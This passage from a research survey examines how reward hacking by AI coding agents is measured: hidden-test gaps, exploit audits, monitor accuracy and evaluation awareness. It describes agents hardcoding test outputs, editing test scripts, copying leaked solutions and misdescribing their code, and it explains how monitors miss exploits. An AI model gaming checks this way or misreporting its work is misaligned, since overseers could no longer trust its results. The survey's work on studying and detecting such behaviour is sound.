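When a model passes nearly all the visible tests, the gap between its visible and hidden pass rates is roughly the share of hidden tests it fails. Suppose two models both have a visible pass rate of 0.99, but their hidden pass rates are 0.55 and 0.80, giving gaps of 0.44 and 0.19. The first model looks more than twice as prone to reward hacking, but neither has necessarily cheated. Honest work would produce the same hidden pass rates if each hidden test combined three features, and each feature independently worked in combination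 82% of the time in the first model's programs and 93% in the second's (0.82³ ≈ 0.55 and 0.93³ ≈ 0.80).

Ranking models by their gaps then gives the same order as ranking them by hidden pass rate. If we reverse the gap's sign so that higher means safer, its capability correlation is therefore the correlation between general capability and scores on a hard programming test. Models that do well on one ability test tend to do well on others, so we should expect a strongly positive correlation even if all the models are equally honest.

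The formula can also give very weak models a good score. On SpecBench's C compiler task, some agents produced programs that didn't work at all, so their gap was zero, the same as for a perfect compiler. Across a wide enough range of models, the gap might first grow with capability, as models become able to pass the visible tests, and then shrink as they become able to pass the hidden ones.

### The case for calling it reward hacking

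Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. They argue that the hidden tests add no new requirements, because the specification already says that the features must work together, and the reference solutions pass both sets of tests. An agent that met the specification would therefore have no gap.

That is true, but an agent with a gap hasn't necessarily cheated. It may have tried to meet the specification and failed.

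In the paper's most striking example, an agent running OpenAI's Codex certainly cheated. It had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up each program and produced the stored output. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

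Even in this case, the model was only partly responsible for the final score. Earlier in the same run, it had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software around the model picked the lookup table instead because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote each feature separately and never got the features to work together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues class this as a moderate case and say it was not deliberate reward hacking, yet by their measure the full 65-point gap is reward hacking.

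Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a different set of tests. Its gap on SpecBench was 14.5 points, although nobody had developed it against SpecBench's visible tests. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The researchers see this as reward hacking of the original tests, which checked only valid programs, but it could just as well be an oversight by the model or its supervisors.

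A better experiment showed agents some tests that combined features. If agents neglect combinations only because no visible test covers them, these extra tests should close the gap. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could have done much of the work earlier but hadn't. This supports the researchers' view better than the average gap does, though the extra tests would also have helped an honest agent find its bugs. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. The researchers suggest that those combinations were hard to implement, in which case the gap measured ability.

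### Gaps without any chance to cheat

Test overfitting is software engineers' older name for code that passes the tests at hand but fails others. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had two models fix real bugs and separately write tests for the fixes. Among the fixes that passed these tests, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the projects' own hidden tests. The models had not yet adjusted their fixes to the generated tests, so these failures can't have come from gaming those tests.

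The researchers then let the models revise the failed fixes using the generated tests. The share of passing fixes that failed the hidden tests rose only to 25.5% and 35.9%, so most of the problem existed before the models had tests to exploit. Ahmed and colleagues add that weak tests as well as weak code may be to blame, but they did not try to separate the two causes.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a library of reusable components. In six runs, the agents had no access to the researchers' 222 tests, and their libraries failed between 33 and 74 of them. The researchers call these failures "honest gaps".

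In 12 other runs, the agents could run the tests but saw only their names and results. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of the 12, at least one of the library's four main parts was missing or unused, because the agent had built that behaviour into a demonstration page instead. Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, since the tests were fair. It fits the broader definition, though, because the agents got a high score without delivering what the user had asked for. Comparing scores on visible and hidden tests would not have revealed the problem if both sets had run on the demonstration page.

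### Checking hidden tests against human review

Someone has to read the code to find out how well hidden tests detect cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used 154 difficult problems from a programming benchmark and made cheating easy by letting the agent open and edit the file of test cases and the script that ran them. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. They also had other models judge the solutions, checked for edits to the test files, and reviewed flagged cases themselves.

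Nine of the problems are ambiguous, meaning their tests reject some valid answers or contradict the instructions. In one, the agent must find any pair of numbers that meets a condition, but for one input the tests accept only the pair 20250126 and 1. An agent can hardly pass such a test without copying the expected answer.

The table shows results for three commercial coding agents. The researchers counted hardcoding answers and tampering with tests as hacking. They put heuristic solutions, such as returning 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right, in a separate category of misaligned behaviour.

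| Agent | Honest and correct, solvable problems | Hacked, solvable | Heuristic, solvable | Hacked, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 77.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 42.1% | 2.1% | 20.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0% | 22.2% |

There are only nine ambiguous problems, so the figures in the last column represent four, three and two cases. Still, the hacking rates there are so much higher that the choice of problems clearly affects them strongly.

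On the 145 solvable problems, the three agents submitted 435 solutions, nine of which passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Two of the nine were reward hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest. Each honest solution failed one hidden test, usually because the program was too slow. On the ambiguous problems, all five such solutions were reward hacks.

Hidden tests caught only four of the 33 hacked or heuristic solutions that, by the paper's count, Claude Code submitted to solvable problems. Those four passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Three heuristics passed every test, and the other 26 solutions failed even the visible tests. Gemini edited the testing script on one problem but submitted a correct program, so no hidden test could have flagged the edit.

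Model judges did much better. On solvable problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no known hacks or heuristics. However, Gabor and colleagues had too many solutions to read them all, so they would probably have missed any cheat that every automatic check missed. They also expect judging to be harder in large codebases than in short contest problems, and note that other researchers have had less success with model judges.

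### The downward trend among Anthropic models

Gabor and colleagues then compared ten models in a common setup, using GPT-5 as the judge instead of hidden tests. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems hacked less, on both solvable and ambiguous problems. Newer models in this group also hacked less than older ones, but there was no significant trend over time across all developers.

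The researchers caution that Anthropic's models may not have become less inclined to hack, because hacking may have moved to harder tasks. A fixed set of problems can't show this shift. Suppose a model cheats on 5% of the problems it can't solve and never on the others. If it can't solve 40% of a benchmark, its overall hacking rate is 2%. A successor that can't solve 20% has a rate of 1%, though it is just as likely to cheat on a problem it can't solve.

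The ambiguous problems offer a partial check, because greater skill doesn't help much when the tests reject valid answers. The decline on those problems is therefore evidence that Anthropic's models became less inclined to cheat, though it is weak because there are only nine problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, draws no conclusion about the general effect of scale from differences in hacking rates between models.

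### When a gap is evidence of cheating

A gap between visible and hidden test scores is stronger evidence of reward hacking when the hidden tests are no harder than the visible ones. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, using slightly altered versions of the visible tests as the hidden tests. A program that converts dates correctly should handle a few new dates as easily as the visible ones, but a program that hardcodes the visible answers will fail. In SpecBench, a program can fail the hidden tests because they are harder, which would be evidence of incomplete work rather than reward hacking.

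Failing a hidden test does not prove that a particular solution cheated, even when the hidden tests closely match the visible ones. EvilGenie drew its hidden tests at random from the same pool as the visible ones, and four of the nine suspicious solutions to solvable problems were still honest. The number of hidden tests failed helps distinguish cheating from honest mistakes. A program that passes almost every visible test but no similar hidden test probably hard-codes the answers, while one that fails a single hidden test may only have a bug.

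Reading the code usually shows whether a program that passes only the visible tests is a hack. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to hack, gives two examples of programs from the same model that passed the visible tests without solving the problem. One was a hack that returned 6 for the first visible input, 14 for the second and 0 for everything else. The other, which was not a hack, used a general method for adding up periods of time but mishandled periods that overlapped.

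*Countdown-Code* uses a model judge to confirm cheating and reports confirmed cheats as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, so a model that passes none doesn't get a perfect hacking rate of zero. But this measure leaves out failed attempts to cheat, which EvilGenie found in several of Claude Code's solutions. A developer that wants to show its new model cheats less also needs to count those attempts, which a hidden-test gap can't detect.

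## Reward hacking measured by counting exploits

Some evaluators count exploits directly instead of comparing test scores. They read the record of what an agent did, or plant a shortcut and record whether the agent takes it. This makes them less likely to mistake an ordinary bug for cheating, which can happen when they measure the hidden-test gap. But the count still depends on the agent's capability as well as its propensity to cheat.

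### Four factors in one rate

Suppose an agent cheats only when it can't finish a task honestly. The hacking rate that an evaluator observes is then a product of four probabilities:

observed hacking rate = inability × discovery × willingness × detection

- Inability is the probability that the agent can't finish the task honestly.
- Discovery is the probability that an agent in that position finds an exploit.
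- Willingness is the probability that it uses an exploit it has found.
- Detection is the probability that the evaluator notices an exploit the agent has used.

Only willingness is a propensity. As general capability grows, inability falls and discovery rises. Detection may also fall if more capable agents use subtler exploits. The three invented models below are ordered from least to most capable, and each uses half of the exploits it finds.

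| Model | Inability | Discovery | Willingness | Detection | Observed rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Strong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.7% | 4.5% |

The observed rate more than triples from the weak model to the middling one, then falls below the weak model's rate for the strong one, though willingness to cheat never changes. A developer that replaced the middling model with the strong one could truthfully report that observed reward hacking had fallen by more than three quarters. The strong model cheats slightly more often than the weak one, but its observed rate is lower because the evaluator misses 40% of its exploits.

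Whether hacking correlates positively or negatively with capability therefore depends on which models a study includes. Hacking increases from the weak model to the middling one, then decreases to the strong one.

### Scale AI's audit of passing runs

Observed rates in recent models have risen and fallen in much the same way. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed a task, covering 29 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

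Software scanned each run for suspicious actions. One language model then judged whether the agent had earned its pass, a second challenged the verdict, and a third settled any disagreement. The models called a pass a violation only if they found evidence of a specific exploit, intent, and relevance to the grade. Other unearned passes went into a separate category, including one where the agent had put its tests in the wrong file.

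The biggest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents make changes to real software projects.

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% | 0–4% |

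Most violations by Fable 5 and Sol involved a copy of the official solution, which the agents could find in the project's version history.

Inability can't explain the rise in violations from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5. On 25 of the 49 tasks, Fable 5 committed a violation where the older Opus 4.7 had passed without one, and the reverse happened only once. Fable 5 could presumably have solved many of those 25 tasks honestly. Either it found exploits that Opus 4.7 had missed, or it was more willing to use them. The number of attempts doesn't explain the rise either. Opus 4.7 had three tries at each task and Fable 5 had one. Because a single passing run with a violation was enough to count against a model on that task, the extra tries should have made Opus 4.7 look worse.

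These 25 tasks also show that the four-factor formula is too simple, because agents sometimes cheat when it isn't a last resort. Inability is better understood as the probability that solving the task honestly looks too hard or too slow to the agent compared with using an exploit.

### Why the newest models' rates fell

The audit's exploit rates cover only the tasks that a model passed. If a model stops exploiting a task that it can't do honestly, it fails that task, and the task no longer counts toward its rate. Fable 5.1 passed only 36 of the 49 tasks, so its lower rate might have come from a different mix of tasks.

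Luo and colleagues checked this against Fable 5's results on the same 36 tasks. Fable 5 committed violations on 24 of them (66.7%) and Fable 5.1 on 4 (11.1%), so the mix of tasks accounts for only about 7 points of the drop from 73%.

The 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 failed are more informative, because Fable 5 had passed 12 of them with a violation. Fable 5.1 evidently couldn't solve these 12 honestly, at least in its one attempt, so it still had a reason to cheat. It can't have cheated successfully without being detected, because a successful exploit would have produced a pass. Fable 5.1 could probably also find the exploits that Fable 5 had found. If those exploits were still available, the most likely explanation is that Fable 5.1 was less willing to use them.

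Luo and colleagues used the runs as recorded and did not standardise the configurations, so some sets of runs may have had access to version history or the internet while others did not. If Fable 5.1 had no access to version history during its runs, it would have failed the same 12 tasks however willing it was to cheat. The researchers therefore decline to credit better alignment.

Changing the test environment alone can have an effect this large. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested the same 13 models on multistep data and programming tasks, first in an ordinary environment and then in one with restricted file access and stricter checks. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 88%, compared with about 85% from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Task success barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%).

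The case for a change in willingness is stronger for GPT-6 Astra, because its violations also nearly disappeared on three other benchmarks in the audit. GPT-5.6 Sol committed violations on 19 of the 166 tasks it passed on those benchmarks, and Astra on 1 of 144. One blocked route on SWE-Bench Pro could not have caused that drop. A change in willingness also fits OpenAI's ExploitGym experiment, in which Astra failed nearly all of its assigned problems but still left the forbidden target alone.

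Greater programming skill doesn't explain Astra's result on SWE-Bench Pro well either. Astra passed at least 63 of the tasks that Sol had exploited, all without a violation. But the much older GPT-5.1 Codex had passed all 104 tasks with only two violations, so Sol could probably have done many of them honestly as well. (The judges considered another 29 of GPT-5.1 Codex's passes unearned, without enough evidence of deliberate exploitation.)

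Fable 5.1's improvement was less general. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, it committed violations on 2 of 67 shared tasks, compared with 1 for Fable 5. On Agents' Last Exam, each model committed violations on 2 of 21. Neither benchmark shows an improvement, though the counts are too small to rule out a general one.

### Experiments that change one factor

A researcher who controls the environment can make a task harder to solve honestly without changing anything else. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with text games. With each game, they gave the agent a file system containing planted exploits, such as a file with the answer in it. Software recorded every use of an exploit. They then made the games harder, for instance by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two or raising the number of disks in the Tower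 of Hanoi from three to seven.

Most of the five models hacked more as the games got harder. This supports Gabor and colleagues' caution that a stronger model may cheat less on a fixed set of problems only because it finds them easier.

Thaman found the same effect in longer tasks. The hard versions had more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but the same exploits, and a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had never cheated on the standard versions, cheated on 1.8% and 1.2% of the hard ones. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but 13 increases out of 13 are very unlikely to be due to chance. A model may therefore score zero on easy tasks because it had no need to cheat, so that score is weak evidence of how it would behave on harder ones.

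Roth and colleagues also varied how hard the exploit was to find. At one extreme, they told the agent where the answer was, and at the other they encrypted the answer and buried it among many other files. Hacking fell as the answer became harder to reach. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked in every run when they knew the location and never did otherwise. A benchmark that used only the harder versions would have given both models a perfect score. (An agent might reasonably take being told where the answer is as permission to read it, though, so the 100% rate may exaggerate their willingness to cheat.)

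Some exploits are too difficult for weaker models. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted the answers. A weaker model might have the same tendency to exploit the test but lack the ability.

Training also affects how often models exploit tasks. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and early training but differ in later training. R1-Zero, whose later training was reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9% of tasks, and V3 exploited 0.6%. Their success rates were much closer, at 81.2% and 77.8%, so a difference in task skill can hardly explain the gap. Reinforcement learning may have made R1-Zero more willing to cheat or better at finding ways to do it, but the comparison doesn't show which.

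Across all of Thaman's models, the rank correlation between task success and exploit rate is 0.06. Across the 12 models on Roth and colleagues' leaderboard, the correlation between hacking and the rate of winning without hacking is 0.22. Reversing the signs so that higher means safer gives −0.06 and −0.22. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Capability could still matter, because more capable models may have less need to hack but be better at discovering exploits, and these effects could cancel out. Differences in training also add variation.

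### Optional shortcuts

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents cheat when they don't have to. Seven agents built statistical models from tables of synthetic data. In one task, the same entities, such as customers, appeared in both the training data and the public test data. An agent could learn the general pattern, or get a better public score by looking up each customer's earlier results. The lookup was useless on hidden data about new customers.

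Two model judges reviewed each run, and on average they classed 57.1% as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. But Kimi recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs, and its rate in the others was 46.8%. An agent that hardly attempts the task has few chances to cheat, so a low rate can reflect low effort rather than good behaviour.

Misunderstanding can't explain most of the cheating. In half of the runs, nobody told the agents that the solution had to work for new customers, and looking up a customer's history is good practice if the same customers will return. In the other half, the instructions named this shortcut and told agents not to keep any result that relied on it. The overall hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0% with these instructions, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop.

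The effect of difficulty was less consistent here. Hacking fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because more data made the honest pattern easier to learn. But it did not fall in the customer task, where the shortcut remained the easiest way to a high score. The lowest rate, 16.3%, was in a task with no honest solution, in which the agents had to predict coin flips. The rate was low partly because the agents often read the test labels, but the judges didn't count this as hacking if the final solution didn't use them.

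### Impossible tasks

Inability is 1 for every model on impossible tasks, like the ones Anthropic gave Mythos Preview. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the instructions, and told agents to follow the instructions.

Among the models tested, which are now old, the more capable ones generally cheated more. GPT-5, which did best on the original problems, cheated on 54% of one set. But within the Claude family, the newer and more capable Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

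An agent that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that never tries, so the score is not the "noiseless proxy" for the propensity to cheat that Zhong and colleagues describe. Passing takes some skill at finding an exploit, and Thaman describes the benchmark as a measure of the capability to fabricate. The higher rates among stronger models could reflect greater skill at finding exploits, greater willingness to use them, or both.

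Models' willingness to cheat also changes with the instructions. On the simpler problems, a strict prompt that told agents to stop and report flawed tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, and performance on the original problems did not differ significantly between prompts. On the harder problems, when agents could stop and flag a task for human attention, the rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it fell much less for Opus 4.1. A developer that compares two models under a single prompt may therefore find a difference that another prompt would shrink or reverse.

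### How reliable the detectors are

Zhong and colleagues can count a pass as a cheat automatically, and Roth and colleagues' software records each planted exploit. Most other evaluators need someone, usually another model, to decide whether an agent cheated. That model will miss some exploits and also flag some honest runs, which the four-factor formula ignores. With false alarms included,

flagged rate = hacking rate × detection + (1 − hacking rate) × false-alarm rate

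*Terminal Wrench* (2026) gives realistic values for these errors. GPT-5.4 rated the suspiciousness of runs that contained an exploit and of 2,352 legitimate runs. It rated a randomly chosen exploit above a randomly chosen legitimate run 97% of the time when it could read the agent's full reasoning, and 92% of the time when it could see only the agent's actions. But at a threshold that flagged 5% of legitimate runs, removing the reasoning reduced the share of exploits it caught from 82% to 44%.

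If an evaluator uses that threshold and sees only actions, a model that hacks in 10% of runs will be flagged in 8.9% of runs, and one that hacks in 2% of runs will be flagged in 5.8% of runs. The fivefold difference in hacking therefore looks modest, and most of the second model's flags are false alarms.

Monitors miss more cheating on harder tasks. Those that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of cheating on short coding problems but only 42–65% on problems that involved large projects. If developers give more capable agents longer and more complicated work, monitors will probably miss more of the cheating, and measured hacking rates will be lower than the true rates.

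Better monitors can make up for some of this. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), small monitors either missed most exploits or flagged many honest failures, depending on the prompt. A more capable monitor caught 6 to 11 of 14 exploits and raised at most 3 false alarms in 35 honest runs. But upgrading the monitor between two model releases also changes the detection rate, so an evaluator needs to judge the older model's runs again with the new monitor before comparing the two models.

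Researchers have checked automated judges against human labels only on small samples. Two of the Scale AI researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31, and their automated judges matched them on all 31. This is encouraging for clear cases, but it doesn't test the judges on the eight runs where the humans disagreed. In BaitBench, the two automated judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, but this may just mean that they make the same mistakes. On 25 deliberately difficult cases, each judge matched the human label only 19 times, and when the two judges agreed, they matched it in only 18 of 23 cases.

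Thaman's detector used fixed rules. Thaman checked 50 runs it had flagged and 50 it hadn't, and found three false alarms among the flagged runs and no exploits among the unflagged ones. But a sample of 50 can't rule out exploits in as many as 6% of unflagged runs, which is higher than the reported exploit rate for eight of the 13 models. Thaman therefore treats the published rates as lower bounds.

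A model's description of its work can also mislead human reviewers. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of tempting shortcuts. The model cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best, Claude Opus 5.5. When peralice skimmed the runs that the grader had flagged, they looked like false alarms because Fable 5.2's account of its solutions seemed honest, but on closer inspection the account didn't match the code. A reviewer who only skimmed those runs would have cleared them and reported an even lower hacking rate.

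### Models that suspect a test

Even a perfect detector measures only what a model does during the test, and a model that recognises the test may cheat less than it would in ordinary use.

The latest Claude models seem to recognise tests more often than earlier ones. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post about the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, reports figures from Anthropic's automated audits. Investigators with access to the model's internals linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Searching transcripts for remarks about tests would not be enough to find these cases, since Anthropic had already said of Mythos 5 that such awareness was "not always verbalized".

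cheema's complaint is that the system card gives little idea of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in size or even in direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better to make a good impression. It might also behave worse, if it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

The experiment in peralice's post gives one estimate of the effect. In an environment with a tempting shortcut, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The Fable 5.2 estimate also applies to Mythos 5.2, since Mowshowitz notes that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. But the work took only a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also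 have worked partly as an instruction to behave.

Rising test awareness could produce a large apparent improvement by itself. Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 7% of the time when it does. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, its observed cheating rate is 28.6%. A successor that behaves the same way in both situations but suspects a test in 80% of runs has an observed rate of 12.4%.

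Something like this may have happened on peralice's benchmark, where Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 also cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. From these and other runs, peralice concluded that the two models probably lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about equally often. The low rates that Luo and colleagues found for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra could have a similar cause, because SWE-Bench Pro is a public benchmark that a model might recognise. That seems less likely for Fable 5.1, because it reacted little when peralice told it about the test.

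Evaluation awareness doesn't depend on model size alone. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured how well open models could tell test transcripts from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07, while training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. The best of these models scored 0.714, below a human baseline of 0.819. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models from three families for internal signs of awareness. In two of the families, the signal did not strengthen steadily with size and sometimes weakened.

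These open models are much weaker than Mythos 5.2, so awareness of being tested may still increase with capability among the strongest models. But if it depends mainly on training, two models with the same capability score could differ greatly in how often they suspect a test, and their hacking rates would not be comparable.

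## Adjusting alignment scores for capability

When two models differ in capability, a researcher can estimate how much of the gap between their alignment scores capability would predict, and subtract it. The first step is to fit a line through the scores of many models:

predicted alignment score = a + b × capability score

Here a and b are the intercept and slope that fit the models best. Each model's capability-adjusted score is its distance from the line, which statisticians call a residual:

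capability-adjusted score = actual alignment score − predicted alignment score

Suppose the line predicts an alignment score of 70 for a model with an ECI of 140, and 80 for a model with an ECI of 150. A developer's old model, at 140, scored 72, and its new model, at 150, scores 81. The raw score rose by 9 points, but the adjusted score fell from +2 to +1, so the developer has made no differential safety progress on this test.

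The subtraction also works when capability makes a score worse, as it did for sycophancy in 2024. If the line fell from 80 to 70 over the same range and both models scored 72, the new model's adjusted score would be 10 points higher than the old one's.

Partial correlation applies the same idea to a pair of alignment tests. Two tests may rank models alike because both measure alignment, or because both measure capability. The partial correlation is the correlation between their residuals:

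partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xc · r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²))

Here r_xy is the correlation between the two alignment scores, and r_xc and r_yc are their correlations with capability. If the alignment scores correlate at 0.50 with each other, and at 0.70 and 0.60 with capability, the partial correlation is (0.50 − 0.42)/√(0.51 × 0.64), or 0.14, so capability explains most of the correlation between the two scores.

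### OpenAI's 33 alignment evaluations

OpenAI researchers have applied this kind of adjustment to both sycophancy and reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment evaluations. These include public evaluations, such as EvilGenie, MACHIAVELLI and Perez and colleagues' sycophancy questions, and OpenAI's own tests of deception, factuality, reward hacking and other behaviours.

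The researchers suspected that capability affected the scores because broad knowledge may help a model on factuality tests, while a model may score worse on reward-hacking tests because it is skilled enough to carry out a hack.

The capability score is the average of each model's standardised results on GPQA, HMMT (a mathematics tournament) and SWE-Bench Verified (a software engineering test). They regressed every alignment evaluation on this score and repeated their analysis on the residuals. To find out what chance alone would produce, they shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times.

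| Measure | Before adjustment | After adjustment | 95% range by chance, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between evaluations | 0.107 | 0.063 | −0.020 to 0.029 |
| First component's share of variance | 28.2% | 28.8% | 15.3% to 20.8% |
| Mean correlation in predicting a left-out evaluation | 0.288 | 0.165 | −0.097 to 0.101 |

For the last row, the researchers calculated the first component from 32 evaluations and used it to predict how the models would rank on the remaining one.

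Adjusting for capability weakened both the mean correlation and the predictions by about two fifths, so capability accounted for a good part of the agreement between evaluations. The capability score doesn't explain all of it, since the three adjusted figures all lie outside the range expected by chance, but the remaining agreement was weak. Ability benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.73 in Epoch AI's data, more than ten times the adjusted mean here.

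The researchers rescaled the residuals before analysing them, so the first component's 28.8% is a share of the variance left after they had removed capability. Its steady share therefore doesn't mean that capability hardly mattered. Nor does the figure mean that all 33 evaluations measure one trait. If every pair correlated at exactly 0.107, the first component would capture only about 13% of the variance. The actual share is higher partly because chance patterns are large with 13 models, and partly because some groups of evaluations agree closely while others don't.

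Before adjustment, the two sycophancy tests, Perez and colleagues' questions and OpenAI's test of harmful sycophancy, ranked the models in a similar order, but the two reward-hacking tests, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not. The disagreement between the hacking tests fits the evidence that hacking rates depend heavily on how hard the honest solution is and how easily an agent can find the exploit. A developer whose model improves on one of these hacking tests therefore has little reason to expect improvement on the other.

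After adjustment, harmful sycophancy still contributed positively to the first component, along with deception and factuality. OpenAI's less sycophantic models therefore tended to be more honest in other ways, for reasons the capability score doesn't capture. Jagadeesh and colleagues limit their conclusions to this set of OpenAI models.

### Is there a general alignment factor?

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) covered more developers and found much stronger agreement. It tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including sycophancy. In one scenario, a user claims experience with a startup accelerator to get the model to retract its criticism of a business plan. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the responses from 1 to 5, and its grades correlated at 0.84 with human raters' grades on a sample of 50 scenarios.

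The average correlation between behaviours was 0.540. The first component captured 60.2% of the variance, and the second captured 7.8%. Thirty-six of the 37 behaviours had positive weights on the first component, and self-preservation had a weight close to zero (−0.11). Petrova and Burden compare this component to the general factor in human intelligence tests.

They also checked whether their alignment factor just measured capability. The factor's correlation with ECI was 0.72 across the 19 models that had one, so capability statistically accounts for about 52% of the factor's variation. The 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.39 to 0.88, which corresponds to a share of 16% to 78%.

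Petrova and Burden did not repeat the component analysis on residuals, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If capability is related to the behaviours only through the common factor, controlling for capability would lower the average correlation from 0.54 to about 0.33, which is still far above OpenAI's 0.063.

Study design may explain much of the difference. Petrova and Burden used one judge, one grading scale and one style of scenario, so any bias in the judge towards certain models would raise the correlations between all 37 behaviours. OpenAI's evaluations came from many teams and used different graders.

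Petrova and Burden's models also have more varied origins. The closed models averaged 4.05 and the open ones 3.41. A company that invests heavily in alignment probably trains its models against many kinds of bad behaviour, which would produce a general factor even if the behaviours had nothing else in common. Petrova and Burden raise this possibility themselves.

A larger sample gives less support for a single factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly. Three factors, named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

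Refusal tests show why a single alignment score is inadequate. Scores on two tests that reward refusing harmful requests correlated at 0.89 with each other, but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on a test that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A developer could raise its scores on the first two tests by making its model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. However, none of the eight benchmarks specifically tested sycophancy or reward hacking, so those two could still share a common factor.

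Agent-safety benchmarks may agree even less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found a coefficient of concordance of 0.10, where 1 means all four rank the models identically. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so these benchmarks agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

### A trade-off that disappeared

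Researchers can also mistake low agreement for a trade-off between different kinds of safety. In their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between two safety scores across 18 models. Their initial result, from seven models, was −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless behaviour were more willing to carry out harmful tasks themselves.

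The first result could easily have arisen by chance. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets showed a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

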